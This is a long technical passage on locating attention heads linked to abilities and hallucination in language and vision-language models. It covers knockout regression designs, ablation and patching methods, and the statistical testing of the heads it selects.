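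Randomisation also removes most of the correlation between columns. The features of heads (14, 7) and (13, 2) had a correlation of 0.95, which made the lasso's choice between them almost arbitrary. With random knockouts, whether one head is off is, on average, uncorrelated with whether the other is.

Kim, Kang and colleagues (2025), in *Interpreting Attention Heads for Image-to-Text Information Flow in Large Vision–Language Models*, found no significant correlation between a head's knockout coefficient and its attention to the image. In the LLaVA models, heads in early layers attended strongly to the image but contributed little to the answer. A regression on observed image attention, rather than on knockouts, could easily select such heads.

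### Random and balanced patterns

The simplest pattern switches each head off independently with a fixed probability. With a probability of 2% and 100 runs, each head is off twice on average, but about 13% of heads are never off (0.98¹⁰⁰), so the data contain no information about the effect of switching them off. Bair and colleagues therefore prefer a pattern they call stratified, in which every head is off in about the same number of runs.

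Even with a balanced design, the regression may be unable to tell some heads apart. The mathematics experiment on Llama-3.1-8B used 100 runs with 2% of heads off in each, so each head was off in about two runs. 100 runs form 4,950 pairs. If the design assigns 1,024 heads to these pairs at random, nearly one head in five will be off in exactly the same two runs as another head, and no regression can separate the effects of those heads. With 300 runs and each head off in six, exact duplicates almost disappear.

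Their suggested minimum, 100 runs with 1% of heads off, is worse still. Each head is then off in only one run, and so are the roughly nine heads switched off with it. From this data we can identify an important group of ten but not the head responsible.

The strength of the penalty also depends on the units of the outcome. Bair and colleagues set λ to 0.01 without stating the units. For a head that is off in 2% of runs, this excludes effects smaller than about half a unit. That is a very weak penalty if accuracy runs from 0 to 100. If accuracy runs from 0 to 1, the penalty removes any head whose effect is below about 51 percentage points, which would leave almost no heads, so they presumably used percentages.

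### What five heads can do

Bair and colleagues tested six instruction-tuned models on GSM8K. They identified heads using 100 questions and measured the effect on the full test. The general loss in the table is the average drop in score across four tests of common sense, reading and knowledge.

| Model | Heads | Intact GSM8K accuracy (%) | Fall with five heads off (points) | Share of accuracy lost | General loss (points) |
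|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-1B | 512 | 32.9 | 22.8 | 69% | 1.0 |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 672 | 65.7 | 40.8 | 62% | 1.3 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 1,024 | 78.5 | 40.6 | 52% | 1.0 |
| Qwen-2.5-3B | 512 | 63.5 | 31.7 | 50% | 0.7 |
| Qwen-2.5-7B | 784 | 82.6 | 60.5 | 73% | 1.0 |
| Qwen-2.5-14B | 1,920 | 45.8 | 23.3 | 51% | 0.2 |

Removing five random heads from Llama-3.1-8B lowered GSM8K accuracy by about six points, so the selected heads matter much more than most. Removing the heads found with GSM8K also lowered accuracy on simple arithmetic by 60 points, and removing the heads found with arithmetic lowered GSM8K accuracy by 37.

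Results for the other abilities varied more. Accuracy on a coding test fell by 7 to 49 points, the number of swear words by 22% to 80%, and rhyming by 17 to 33 points. The general loss was at most 3.7 points on average, but some individual losses were larger. Removing the coding heads from Qwen-2.5-7B lowered its score on HellaSwag, a test of common sense, from 80.4 to 71.3.

Bair and colleagues conclude that larger models localise abilities more strongly. The drops in accuracy, measured in percentage points, partly support this, but they depend on how accurate each model was when intact. As a share of intact accuracy, the loss shrinks with model size in the Llama models and shows no trend with size in the Qwen models.

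### The cost of the search

An alternative is a greedy search, which tests every head alone, removes the most important one, and repeats until it has five. In Llama-3.1-8B this takes 5,120 evaluations, each a run through the question set. Removing the heads it found lowered GSM8K accuracy by 55.4 points. Testing each head once and removing the top five took 1,024 evaluations and lowered accuracy by 47.9 points. The balanced knockout design used only 100 evaluations, and removing the heads it chose lowered accuracy by 48.4 points.

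That last figure comes from one favourable run. Over repeated runs, the average fall was 40.6 points with 100 evaluations, 44.1 with 200 and 52.4 with 300. The reported searches for the four abilities used between 100 and 400 evaluations.

These counts leave out the runs needed to find good settings. Bair and colleagues recommend trying 100, 200 and 300 runs, each with 1%, 2% and 5% of heads off. If every combination uses new patterns, the search takes 1,800 evaluations, more than the 1,024 needed to test each head once. The design saves the most evaluations when the settings can be fixed in advance or the model has many thousands of heads.

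### How reliable the list is

Bair and colleagues compared their selections with the ranking from testing each head alone. On average, the knockout regression recovered only 33% of the top five heads with 100 evaluations, 40% with 200 and 53% with 300. Even for the top two heads, it recovered an average of 50% with 100 evaluations, so it often missed one of them.

They explain that two heads, (16, 21) and (15, 13), account for most of the effect of either list. The evidence for these two is good. Removing both lowers GSM8K accuracy by 35 points, and earlier research on arithmetic had found that they attend to the first and second number in a calculation.

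The other heads may matter more than this suggests. When Bair and colleagues removed five selected heads one after another, accuracy fell by 28.1, 2.6, 3.1, 5.8 and 8.8 points in turn. Removing the fifth head lowered accuracy more than removing the second, third or fourth, so either the ranking is noisy or the effects don't simply add up. Both are likely, given that each head was off in about two runs.

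The ranking could be noisy. If a run's accuracy varies by about 5 points around the linear prediction, and a head is off in two runs, its estimated effect has a standard error of roughly 5/√2, or 3.5 points. Among a thousand heads with no effect, the largest apparent drop in accuracy would then be around 11 points, so a head with a 28-point effect stands out but one with a 5-point effect doesn't. The design works well for finding one or two dominant heads quickly, but a list of five from this many runs probably includes some by chance.

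### Heads that break everything

Removing a single universal head can lower accuracy far more than removing five task-specific ones. In Llama-3.1-8B, removing head (1, 29) lowered average accuracy by 81 points on mathematics, 63 on coding and 38 on the general tests. Without this head, the model repeated one sentence of its reasoning on mathematics problems and answered every question on one coding test with the same prime-checking function. Bair and colleagues found universal heads in all three Llama models and two of the three Qwen models, always in the first two layers.

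They removed universal heads from the lists before reporting results, so the small general losses in the table partly reflect that filter. An analyst who studies only one ability cannot apply the filter.

Other heads seem to handle a particular question format, such as multiple choice. Removing head (0, 14) from Llama-3.2-3B lowered accuracy on MMLU from 60.4% to 23.7%, slightly below the 25% expected from guessing, but lowered GSM8K accuracy by only 1.3 points. Someone who measured hallucination with a multiple-choice test could mistake such a head for one that stores or retrieves facts.

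### Modelling interactions with ProxySPEX

The effects of removing heads are not additive if one head can take over from another. Suppose either A or B is enough for a task, so removing one alone doesn't change the score, but removing both lowers it by 40 points. The correct model then needs a term for the pair, x_AB Φ_A Φ_B, with x_AB = −40. But 1,024 heads form 523,776 pairs, and larger groups could matter too.

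*ProxySPEX* (Butler, Agarwal and colleagues, 2025) searches for such groups without listing them all. It fits gradient-boosted trees, a series of small decision trees in which each corrects the errors of the earlier ones. A tree that splits on head A and then on head B can represent a joint effect of the two heads. The method then extracts the largest single and joint effects from the fitted trees. It relies on the pattern that when a group of heads has a large joint effect, smaller groups of those heads usually have effects too.

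The ProxySPEX paper applied its method to Llama-3.1-8B on high-school history questions from MMLU, using three layers at a time. Each group of layers has 96 heads, and the paper tested 5,000 random subsets with about half the heads off. At every reported level of pruning, keeping the heads ProxySPEX chose gave higher test accuracy than keeping those a lasso chose. With only 111 test questions, the standard error is over four points, so small differences between the methods could be noise. Interactions, especially between heads in the same layer, accounted for more of the variation in deeper layers.

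Bair and colleagues compared the two methods on GSM8K. Knocking out the five heads that ProxySPEX chose after 500 evaluations lowered accuracy by 41.9 points, and knocking out the five that the lasso chose after 300 lowered it by 41.1. This doesn't show that interactions are unimportant, because ProxySPEX had a tenth of its original number of evaluations. Its search was also easier, though, since it considered only 96 heads in layers 14 to 16, apparently including the two main arithmetic heads. The 0.8-point difference is far smaller than the usual variation between runs.

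The share of heads knocked out explains much of the apparent disagreement. When it is 2%, a given pair is knocked out together in one run out of 2,500, so interactions hardly affect the results. That rate rises to a quarter of the runs when half the heads are knocked out.

### Switching off three quarters of the heads

Kim and colleagues went further and switched off 75% of the heads at a time. They asked ten vision-language models to name the main object in a picture, and kept 200 pictures that the model identified correctly. For each picture they ran 10,000 knockout patterns and recorded the model's score for the correct word. They then fitted an elastic net to 80% of the patterns and tested it on the rest.

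They turned to this design because removing heads one at a time revealed little. In 80% of cases with LLaVA-1.5-7B, no single head accounted for more than 5% of the score, and they suggest that other heads compensate for the missing one. In each of the ten models, the additive regression explained at least 77% of the variance in the score on average. Preserving or removing 80% of the score took fewer heads when they were ranked by the regression than when they were ranked by single knockouts or attention.

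In the example of A and B, if B is off with probability p, removing A lowers the score by 40p points on average. That is 0.8 points when p is 2% and 30 points when p is 75%. A high knockout rate therefore lets an additive model detect heads that back each other up, although each coefficient then measures a head's effect in a badly damaged model.

Kim and colleagues could knock out so many heads partly because their knockout was mild. They replaced what each head could read from the picture with an average over other pictures and left the text alone. Zeroing the outputs of 75% of the heads instead would probably produce nonsense in a model that has to write full answers. Bair and colleagues tried knockout rates of up to 10% and always settled on 5% or less.

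The method is also slow, taking about 0.81 hours per picture on one graphics processor, or around 160 hours for 200 pictures. Each fit explains one answer, so it can't directly estimate a head's effect on a hallucination rate.

### Changing the outcome to hallucination

Bair and colleagues use accuracy as the outcome and look for negative coefficients, which identify heads that the ability depends on. If the outcome is the hallucination rate, a negative coefficient means that removing the head lowers the rate, so the head promotes hallucination, while a positive coefficient means that the head helps prevent it. Kim and colleagues code an intact head as 1, which would reverse both signs.

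Some heads probably promote hallucination while others suppress it. Jiang, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Causal Evidence for Attention Head Imbalance in Modality Conflict Hallucination*, studied questions that assume something false about a picture. They replaced each head's activation with its activation on a neutral version of the question, and measured how the model's preference for the false answer changed. In all five models, some heads increased this preference and others reduced it.

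The top five resisting heads accounted for 27% of the total resisting effect on average, but the top five driving heads accounted for only 14% of the driving effect. If other hallucinations follow this pattern, the sparsity assumption is weakest for the driving heads, which an analyst would most like to find.

The hallucination rate alone is also a poor outcome variable, because a model can lower it by saying less. Sandhu, Senapati and Kammachi (2026), in *Targeting the Attention Heads Behind Object Hallucination in LLaVA*, selected 32 heads, retrained only those, and penalised object words when the heads attended weakly to the picture. The share of captions with an invented object fell from 37% to 23%, but the average caption shrank from 61 words to 30, and the share of real objects mentioned fell from 78% to 70%. Their training favoured short captions, so the heads may not explain the shortening.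 But a regression on the hallucination rate alone would link a head to hallucination even if removing it lowered the rate only by shortening the captions.

It is better to classify each answer as correct, wrong, refused or broken and fit one regression per class, which requires no extra runs of the model. The invented results below are for a model whose answers are 50% correct, 40% wrong, 8% refused and 2% broken. The middle columns give the change in percentage points when a head is off.

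| Head | Correct | Wrong | Refused | Broken | Wrong answers as a share of attempts |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None removed | – | – | – | – | 44% |
| A | +3 | −6 | +3 | 0 | 39% |
| B | −1 | −8 | +9 | 0 | 40% |
| C | −20 | −15 | 0 | +35 | 45% |
| D | −12 | +12 | 0 | 0 | 58% |

C looks like the best head to remove if we count only wrong answers, but removing it breaks the text. If the labelling rule counts broken text as hallucination, C's effect becomes +20, and C seems to prevent hallucination. Dividing wrong answers by attempts (correct plus wrong answers) corrects the misleading result for C but barely distinguishes A from B, even though only removing A produces more correct answers, while removing B mainly makes the model refuse.

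*Mechanisms of Prompt-Induced Hallucination in Vision-Language Models* (2026) uses a strict version of this idea. The prompt states a wrong number of objects. A knockout succeeds only if the model switches from that number to the true one, so refusals and nonsense don't count as successes.

The choice of questions also matters, because if the intact model gets them all wrong, any damage can only lower the number of wrong answers. Including questions that it gets right shows whether the damage causes new errors. Yang, Li and colleagues (2025) had a similar problem in *Understanding and Mitigating Hallucination in Large Vision-Language Models*, when they removed the 1,024 heads of a LLaVA model one at a time. They scored each head by how much its removal lowered the probability of hallucinated words, minus its effect on other words. They report that the score didn't work well without the subtraction.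 *Mitigating Object Hallucinations in LVLMs via Attention Imbalance Rectification* (2026) bases its score on the same difference.

### Sampling error and small effects

A hallucination rate near 50%, measured on 100 questions, has a standard error of 5 points. Using the same questions in every run makes comparisons between runs more precise, because most answers won't change. If a knockout changes 10% of the answers, each equally likely to become a hallucination or stop being one, the difference from the intact model has a standard error of about 3.2 points, compared with 7.1 for two separate samples of questions.

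This is still a lot of noise if each head has a small effect. Suppose removing a head lowers the hallucination rate by 2 points, and runs vary by 5 points around the linear prediction. Reducing the standard error of the head's coefficient to 0.5 points takes about 100 runs with that head off. With 5% of heads off at a time, this means 2,000 runs, or 200,000 answers to generate and label. A total of 100 runs was enough to find the main arithmetic heads, but would be far too few to reliably detect effects this small.

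A continuous outcome needs less data. Jiang and colleagues use the log-probability of the false answer minus that of the correct one, which captures shifts too small to change the answer. It also doesn't require generating or labelling text. But it compares only two fixed answers, so it can't detect a shift towards refusing. An analyst could use it to screen the heads and then check the most promising ones on full answers.

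Backup heads are also hard to detect this way. If ten heads all push towards a false answer and any few of them are enough to produce it, removing 2% of heads at random will rarely remove enough of them to change the answer. A higher knockout rate would reveal them but could make the text incoherent. As a compromise, the analyst could switch off half the heads in only a few layers at a time, as Butler and colleagues do. For questions about a supplied document, the analyst could adapt the method of Kim and colleagues by replacing only what the heads read from the document. The analyst could also switch off whole clusters of heads with correlated features, which would reduce the number of columns too.

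### A knockout design for hallucination

For a model with about 1,000 heads, a reasonable procedure is:

1. **Choose the questions.** Take 100 to 200, about half of which the intact model answers correctly, and use the same ones in every run.
2. **Find the universal heads.** Remove each head in the first two layers alone and check for broken text. Leave any universal heads on in all later runs, because a run without one says little about the others.
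3. **Set the knockout rate with a pilot.** Try 2%, 5% and 10%, and use the highest rate at which broken text stays rare.
4. **Balance the patterns.** Switch each head off equally often, and check that no two heads are off in exactly the same runs.
5. **Screen with the log-probability difference,** using at least 2,000 runs. Choose λ by how well the fit predicts runs held out from it. Choosing the settings that lower hallucination most would favour heads whose removal silences the model.
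6. **Check the additive model.** If it predicts the held-out runs poorly, fit boosted trees to the same data and see whether they do better.
7. **Repeat the fit on random halves of the runs,** and keep the heads that both halves select reliably, with their signs.
8. **Remove each remaining head alone on new questions,** and report the change in correct, wrong, refused and broken answers. Then remove the heads with negative coefficients together, since heads that back each other up may show an effect only as a group.

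## Testing whether the selected heads cause hallucination

Knockout regression searches all the heads at once. An experimenter who already has a short list from an observational regression can instead intervene on just those heads, on new questions, and see whether the model hallucinates less. This takes far fewer runs of the model, so the experimenter can add stricter controls.

### Four ways to intervene on a head

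| Intervention | What replaces the head's output | Question it answers |
|---|---|---|
| Zero ablation | Zero | Do the answers depend on what this head writes? |
| Mean ablation | The head's average output over many questions | Do the answers depend on how its output varies between questions? |
| Scaling | The same output multiplied by α | Does hallucination rise and fall with the size of the output? |
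| Activation patching | The head's output from another run | Can output from a run without the error remove the error? |

Zero ablation and mean ablation can give different results. Suppose a head raises the score of a made-up name by 1.2 when the model hallucinates and by 0.8 when it answers correctly, and that the two cases are equally common. On the hallucinated answers, zero ablation lowers the name's score by 1.2. Mean ablation replaces the head's contribution with its average, 1.0, so the score falls by 0.2. If the head raises the name's score by the same amount on every question, mean ablation doesn't change the score.

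Zero ablation would reveal that head, but Huang points out that a head's output is never exactly zero in training, so new errors may come from the unfamiliar input to later layers. The two methods often rank heads similarly. Yang and colleagues found a rank correlation of 0.96 between them in LLaVA-7B, a vision-language model. However, Jiang and colleagues had to use zero ablation because substituting average outputs made their models' text unstable. Because each method has weaknesses, it is safest to run both.

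Scaling works as it does for neurons, and setting α = 0 is the same as zero ablation. If a head promotes hallucination, the hallucination rate should fall when α is below 1 and rise when it is above 1. If accuracy drops in both directions, as it did in one of the neuron experiments, damage to the model is the more likely explanation. *Intervene-All-Paths* (2025) uses scaling to reduce hallucination in vision-language models, turning down heads linked to hallucination and turning up heads that seem to suppress it.

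Jiang and colleagues used activation patching. They reran each false-premise question about a picture, replacing one head's output with its output from a run on the neutral version of the question. The head's score is how much this lowered L, the log-probability of the false answer minus that of the correct one, averaged over 256 examples. If L falls from 2.0 to 1.4, the score is 0.6, which means that the head's original output favoured the false answer. A negative score means that it favoured the correct answer.

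When the model answers a question from memory, there is often no suitable second run to patch from. The experimenter could create one by adding the correct answer to the prompt as a hint. But some heads would then copy the hint, and a successful patch might show only that copying works.

Removal and patching can also give different results for the same heads. Li, Khargonekar and Shen (2026), in *Causal Localization of Evidence Effects in Transformers*, note that removal may just disrupt the model, while patching can change an answer that other components would have preserved after a removal. They therefore used both scores to choose heads in Pythia-410M, a text model. Eight heads they chose on artificial yes/no prompts also affected accuracy on a task in ordinary language, where the model had to judge which of two states more reports supported. Removing those heads lowered accuracy by 8.2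 points, compared with 0.8 for random heads from the same layers.

Most head regressions use attention weights, which an experimenter can also edit directly. If the regression selected a head because it attends too little to the source, changing where the head attends tests that finding more directly than removing its whole output.

### Removing a head before the output projection

In most software, a layer joins its heads' outputs into one long vector and multiplies it by a single output projection matrix. Every number in the result can include a contribution from every head, so to remove one head, the experimenter has to zero its part of the vector before the multiplication.

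Suppose a layer has two heads that output one number each, 3 and 5, and the projection computes 1 × 3 + 2 × 5 = 13 and 4 × 3 − 1 × 5 = 7. Without the first head, the results are 10 and −5. Zeroing the first number after the projection gives 0 and 7, which removes only part of each head's contribution.

The mistake is easy to make because the software returns the layer's attention output after the projection. Huang found it in an existing program and measured its consequences in GPT-2 small. The effects measured by the wrong and correct methods had a correlation of only 0.057 across the model's heads, and the two methods' top five heads did not overlap. Huang's code now checks that the intervention changes only the chosen head's slice and that turning the intervention off restores the original output.

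Newer models can also make it harder to test one head at a time. In Llama-3.1-8B, groups of four heads share their keys and values, so zeroing the shared values would affect all four. *HeadMem* (2026), which studies heads that retrieve information from long inputs, instead zeroes the outputs of individual heads at every token, both while the model processes the prompt and while it generates a response.

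### When an ablation supports a causal claim

In an October 2026 study, Huang tested all 144 heads of GPT-2 small on a copying task. Each prompt listed four words and then repeated the first three, and the model had to produce the fourth. Huang used 100 examples to choose the five heads whose removal harmed performance most, and another 100 to evaluate them.

The measure was the log-probability of the correct word. Accuracy on the copying task was 99.5%, so removing heads could make the model much less confident without changing its answer. Accuracy was already 0% on a comparison task that involved adding two numbers, so it couldn't fall.

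On the held-out examples, removing one of the five heads lowered the log-probability of the correct word by 0.412 on average, which multiplies its probability by about 0.66. Huang compared this with 1,000 random sets of five heads, which averaged 0.029, and 1,000 sets with the same number of heads in each layer as the selected set, which averaged 0.051. None of these sets had an effect as large as that of the selected heads (p = 0.001 for each comparison). The ranking of the 144 heads was nearly the same on both halves of the data.

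The evidence that the heads were specific to copying was much weaker. Removing them lowered the log-probability of the correct sum by about 0.27, two thirds of the drop for copying. The difference between the tasks, 0.139, was larger than for most random sets of heads but could be due to chance (p = 0.078). In a rerun with 500 examples, it shrank to 0.056 (p = 0.274). Huang concludes that the heads have a real effect on copying, but does not conclude that their role is specific to it.

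General damage is a plausible explanation, since four of the five heads are in the first two layers, where Bair and colleagues found all their universal heads. But arithmetic was a poor comparison task because the model already couldn't do it, so a lower log-probability there doesn't mean it lost an ability. A study of hallucination should compare the effect on hallucination with the effect on tasks the model does well, including questions it normally answers correctly.

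Using only one comparison task is also a weak test of whether a head is specific to the target task. *Necessary, Decodable and Reversible, Yet Not Transferable* (2026) scores a head by how much removing it harms the target task, minus the largest harm to any other family of tasks. A head that matters equally for copying and translation would score zero, even if it had no effect on arithmetic.

Huang removed heads one at a time and averaged the effects, so the control sets needed no extra runs. This method would miss the effects of heads that can compensate for each other's removal. Testing a whole set requires removing its heads together, with separate runs for each control set.

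### A full test of a selected set

For heads that a regression on hallucination has selected, a full test could have these steps:

1. **Write the plan first.** Fix the heads or clusters, the intervention, the outcome and the comparisons before running anything.
2. **Use fresh questions.** Take at least 500 that played no part in fitting the regression or choosing its penalty. Include questions that the model normally gets right, to see whether the intervention causes new errors.
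3. **Draw matched random sets.** Give each set the same number of heads in each layer as the selected set, and leave out the selected heads. With 20 sets the smallest possible p-value is 1/21, or about 0.05, and with 100 it is about 0.01.
4. **Suppress and amplify.** Try α at 0, 0.5, 1.5 and 2, on the selected heads and on the random sets. Add mean ablation as a check.
5. **Sort the answers into correct, wrong, refused and broken.** Whoever labels them, whether a person or a model, shouldn't know which condition an answer came from.
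6. **Measure general ability.** Record the loss on ordinary text, the score on an unrelated test and the length of the answers.
7. **Compare with both baselines.** Use a paired test against the unchanged model, and rank the selected set among the random sets. Correct the p-values for the number of comparisons, as *HeadMem* does.
8. **Take the set apart.** Five heads have 31 possible subsets, and *Necessary, Decodable and Reversible, Yet Not Transferable* removes every one. For a longer list, remove each head alone, and then all but one.

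Some of *HeadMem*'s random 16-head control sets included a single head that mattered a great deal, so the paper repeated the test without it. Including such a head in a control set makes the selected heads look harmless by comparison, and nobody would notice the problem with only one or two random sets.

The controls account for most of the computation. With 100 random sets and 500 questions, each value of α requires 50,000 answers. It takes less computation to measure the log-probabilities of two fixed answers for all 100 sets, and to generate and label full answers for only 20 of them.

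### Comparing answers to the same questions

The unchanged model and the altered model answer the same questions, so the analysis should use the pairs. Suppose that removing the selected heads turns 40 of 500 answers from wrong to right and 20 from right to wrong. The other 440 stay as they were. McNemar's test asks whether the 60 changes are more lopsided than coin flips would be:

(40 − 20)² / (40 + 20) = 6.67

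This gives a p-value of about 0.01. Accuracy rose by 4 points, with a 95% confidence interval of roughly 1 to 7 points. If correct answers rose from 250 to 270 and the analyst treated the two runs as separate samples, the p-value would be about 0.2.

McNemar's test only compares the model without the selected heads to the unchanged model. Suppose the experimenter also removes 100 matched random sets of heads, one set at a time, and four of these removals increase the number of correct answers by at least 20. The p-value for the choice of heads is then (4 + 1) / (100 + 1), or about 0.05, which is much weaker evidence than a p-value of 0.01.

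Refusals can lower the hallucination rate without making more answers correct. Suppose that, in the same experiment, another 30 wrong answers became refusals. The number of correct answers is still 270, and the statistic for correctness is still 6.67. But wrong answers fall from 250 to 200, and the statistic for "wrong or not" is (70 − 20)² / 90 = 27.8. If a report gave only the hallucination rate, readers would see it fall from 50% to 40% without knowing that refusals accounted for 30 of the 50 fewer wrong answers.

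Sandhu and colleagues used a sign-flip test for outcomes that aren't yes or no, such as the share of objects in a caption that are invented. The test reverses the sign of each picture's before-and-after difference at random, repeats this many times, and counts how often the average is at least as large as the real one.

### Hallucination heads in vision-language models

The clearest causal evidence about hallucination heads comes from vision-language models. The researchers chose these heads by intervening on them, not by regression.

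In May 2026, Jiang and colleagues patched every head in five models. To test the top driving and resisting heads, they then zeroed them while the models wrote answers to held-out questions. The table gives the percentage of answers that followed a false premise about an object. In the "conditional" columns, the system zeroes the driving heads only when a detector flags a conflict between the question and the picture.

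| Vision-language model | Driving heads | Unchanged | Driving heads off | Conditional | Accuracy on neutral questions, unchanged | Accuracy on neutral questions, conditional |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 30 | 28.8 | 22.5 | 24.1 | 78.2 | 77.7 |
| Qwen3-VL-8B | 30 | 30.5 | 25.9 | 26.4 | 74.7 | 74.6 |
| LLaVA-NeXT-7B | 50 | 44.4 | 22.4 | 26.2 | 71.9 | 70.0 |
| InternVL3-8B | 47 | 69.0 | 42.9 | 46.8 | 73.5 | 68.8 |
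| LLaVA-7B | 64 | 86.4 | 66.1 | 67.6 | 63.4 | 56.9 |

Removing the driving heads lowered the hallucination rate in every model, by 5 to 26 points. It also lowered the rate for false premises about attributes and relations, although Jiang and colleagues had chosen the heads using only false premises about objects. Removing the same number of random heads barely changed the rate, but this control isn't matched by layer, because the random heads came from all layers and the driving heads are mostly in middle and deep ones. The resisting heads provide a partial check. They are in a similar range of layers, and removing them raised the rate in all five models, so damage to those layers can't fully explain the drop.

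The hallucination label covers only answers that follow the false premise, so a refusal or a different wrong answer would count as an improvement. In InternVL3 and LLaVA, the two models with large accuracy losses, the heads evidently have other useful functions.

Yang and colleagues (ICLR 2025) looked for heads that put invented objects into captions. In LLaVA-7B, the top 20 heads gave text 4.75 times as much attention as the image, compared with 1.35 times for the bottom 20. Sun, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Mitigating Object Hallucination in LVLMs via Attention Imbalance Rectification*, found a similar ratio of 5.1 for such heads in a LLaVA model, but the average head's ratio was 2.4.

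Yang and colleagues then edited the attention of these heads. Whenever a head put more than a fixed share of its attention on text, they set its attention weights on text to zero. In LLaVA-7B, the share of captions with an invented object fell from 51.8% to 29.6%. In MiniGPT-4, where they edited ten heads, it fell from 40.6% to 35.2%. Reducing text attention in random heads had much less effect. In a separate experiment on LLaVA-7B, retraining 30 selected heads brought the rate down to 35.0%, while retraining 30 random heads left it at 54.4%. Human raters rated the quality of the edited model's captions slightly lower, at 3.85 out of 5 compared with 3.99.

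The effect was smaller in some larger models. In LLaVA-v1.6-34B the rate fell from 23.2% to 20.4%, or about 14 captions in 500.

A regression that uses only attention features could easily select a head that has no influence on hallucination. Yang and colleagues found such a head in LLaVA-7B, head (31, 4), which relies heavily on text, as the hallucination heads do. They suggest that such heads keep the text fluent.

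*Mechanisms of Prompt-Induced Hallucination in Vision-Language Models* has better-matched controls. It uses prompts that overstate the number of objects. The researchers replaced the outputs of a few heads with averages and, as a control, did the same with random heads from the same layers. The table gives percentages of answers.

| Vision-language model | Selected heads | False number, unchanged | False number, random heads off | False number, selected heads off | True number, unchanged | True number, selected heads off |
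|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaVA-OneVision-7B | 10 | 42.6 | 37.8 | 1.4 | 45.7 | 77.8 |
| Qwen2-VL-7B | 3 | 56.5 | 54.6 | 3.2 | 37.7 | 70.7 |
| Janus-Pro-7B | 10 | 64.1 | 58.3 | 10.2 | 30.5 | 70.9 |

The rise in true numbers was 62% to 78% as large as the fall in false ones, so most of the improvement came from correcting false numbers. Scores on two general tests changed by less than two points. These results are strong evidence that a few heads cause a narrow kind of hallucination, in which the model copies a wrong number from the prompt.

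These results may not carry over to text models that answer from memory. In all three studies, the picture shows the correct answer and the heads bring in competing information from the text, so the model can use the picture once those heads are removed. If a text model never learned a fact, removing a head could at best make it decline to answer or guess differently.

### Heads chosen by a probe

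No published study appears to have used sparse regression to link heads to hallucination and then removed those heads from the model itself. Van Dijk removed them only from the classifier's inputs, and Binkowski and colleagues left intervention for future work. Jiang and colleagues used a lasso to detect false premises from the averaged output of 40 resisting heads, not to choose heads.

The closest test uses the probes that Choi and colleagues trained on each head. They multiplied each head's output by 1 + λS, where S is the probe's normalised accuracy and λ here sets the adjustment's strength. This amplifies the heads whose outputs best distinguish true answers from false ones.

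On HaluEval, where the model judges whether an answer is factual or hallucinated, the adjustment raised Qwen2.5's accuracy from 27.7% to 35.0% and left Vicuna-7B's almost unchanged at 38.5%. These results are hard to interpret because both text models scored below the roughly 50% expected from guessing, with and without the adjustment. In LLaVA-1.5, a vision-language model, the adjustment reduced the share of captions with an invented object from 23.0% to 21.6%, and to 17.4% when it used head scores from the text model LLaVA-1.5 was built on. The main results have no control that shuffles the scores among heads, so any similar rescaling might have worked as well.

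Two vision-language studies chose heads based on attention, which most regressions also use as input. *Tracing and Mitigating Hallucinations in Multimodal LLMs via Dynamic Attention Localization* (2025) suppressed the 15% of heads in each layer that attended least to the image. This reduced hallucination, but the outputs became shorter and less accurate overall. Suppressing the heads that attended most to the image roughly doubled the hallucination rate.

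Sandhu and colleagues ranked heads by how far their attention to the image dropped around invented objects, then kept the 32 whose removal most changed the probability of those objects. On 200 pictures, retraining these heads left 10% of captions with an invented object. Retraining random heads from the same layers left 40%, no better than the original model. This control is well designed, but the 10% is puzzling. The same kind of retraining gave 26.5% on the main set of 400 pictures, and sampling error is unlikely to explain a gap that large.

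### Reading a null result

If removing the selected heads doesn't change the hallucination rate, the simplest explanation is too little data. Suppose removal changes whether 60 of 500 answers are hallucinated. Changes in one direction must then outnumber those in the other by at least 16, or 3.2 percentage points, for McNemar's test to give a p-value below 0.05. The test could easily miss a smaller effect, so the report should also give the confidence interval.

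Redundancy is another possibility. *Causal Head Gating* (2025) notes that earlier pruning studies could remove many heads, sometimes most of them, with little loss of performance. *Spectral Probe-Circuits* (2026) gives an example from the first layer of one model. Zeroing four heads together cut accuracy on a test task from 84% to 15%, while zeroing four other heads from that layer had no effect. Zeroing the heads in the first group one at a time left accuracy between 60% and 83%. Those separate drops add up to 37 points, compared with 69 when the four were zeroed together.

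Besides removing whole clusters of correlated heads, the experimenter can add heads to the removed set one at a time. *Where Do LLMs Retrieve Network Information?* (2026) starts with the head whose removal does the most harm, keeps it off, then adds whichever head increases the harm most, and repeats. It stops when a step adds less than 5% of the first head's effect, or after ten heads. This can find a head that seems unimportant when removed alone because a backup head compensates for it.

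Compensation differs from redundancy because another head changes its output when the first is removed. Suppose head A adds 1.0 to the score of a false answer and a later head B adds 0.2. When A is removed, B adds 0.9, so the total falls only from 1.2 to 0.9. The experimenter can check for this by removing A while holding later heads at their original outputs. The total then falls to 0.2, and the drop of 1.0 is A's full contribution.

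Finally, a head may only reflect uncertainty, like the invented head (14, 7). The heads that Vazhentsev and colleagues call "uncertainty-aware" could be examples. Similarly, when Tiwari and colleagues removed the features that only their truth classifier relied on, the classifier's output changed but the model's rarely did.

This last explanation becomes more convincing if removing the whole cluster has no effect, holding later heads fixed doesn't change that result, and the confidence interval excludes any effect large enough to matter. Showing that a head adds nothing directly to any answer's score is not enough, because the head can still act through later layers. *Localization Does Not Imply Steerability* (2026), a study of sign errors in mathematics, found late heads like this in a Gemma model. Removing them shifted the balance between the right and wrong sign through later feed-forward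 layers.

The same study found that zeroing every head in one late layer of a Qwen model corrected none of 147 held-out errors in calculating determinants. The true rate of correction is therefore probably below about 2%. This rules out that layer's attention as a practical place to fix the error, but not heads in other layers.

### Reading a positive result

Removing attention heads can reduce hallucination by damaging the model generally, so the loss on ordinary text should be measured too. In *Spectral Probe-Circuits*, accuracy on the test task was 13% after zeroing all 16 heads of the first layer and 15% after zeroing only the four important ones, too close to distinguish general damage from precise removal. Loss on ordinary text rose from 1.71 to 3.96 after zeroing the whole layer, but only to 1.82 after zeroing the four important heads, close to the 1.80 after zeroing the four control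 heads.

More refusals are another possible cause, though removing some heads could instead make the model less likely to decline when it should. *The Unintended Trade-off of AI Alignment* (Mahmoud, Khalil and colleagues, 2025) found that heads supporting false answers in a Llama text model overlap with heads involved in refusing.

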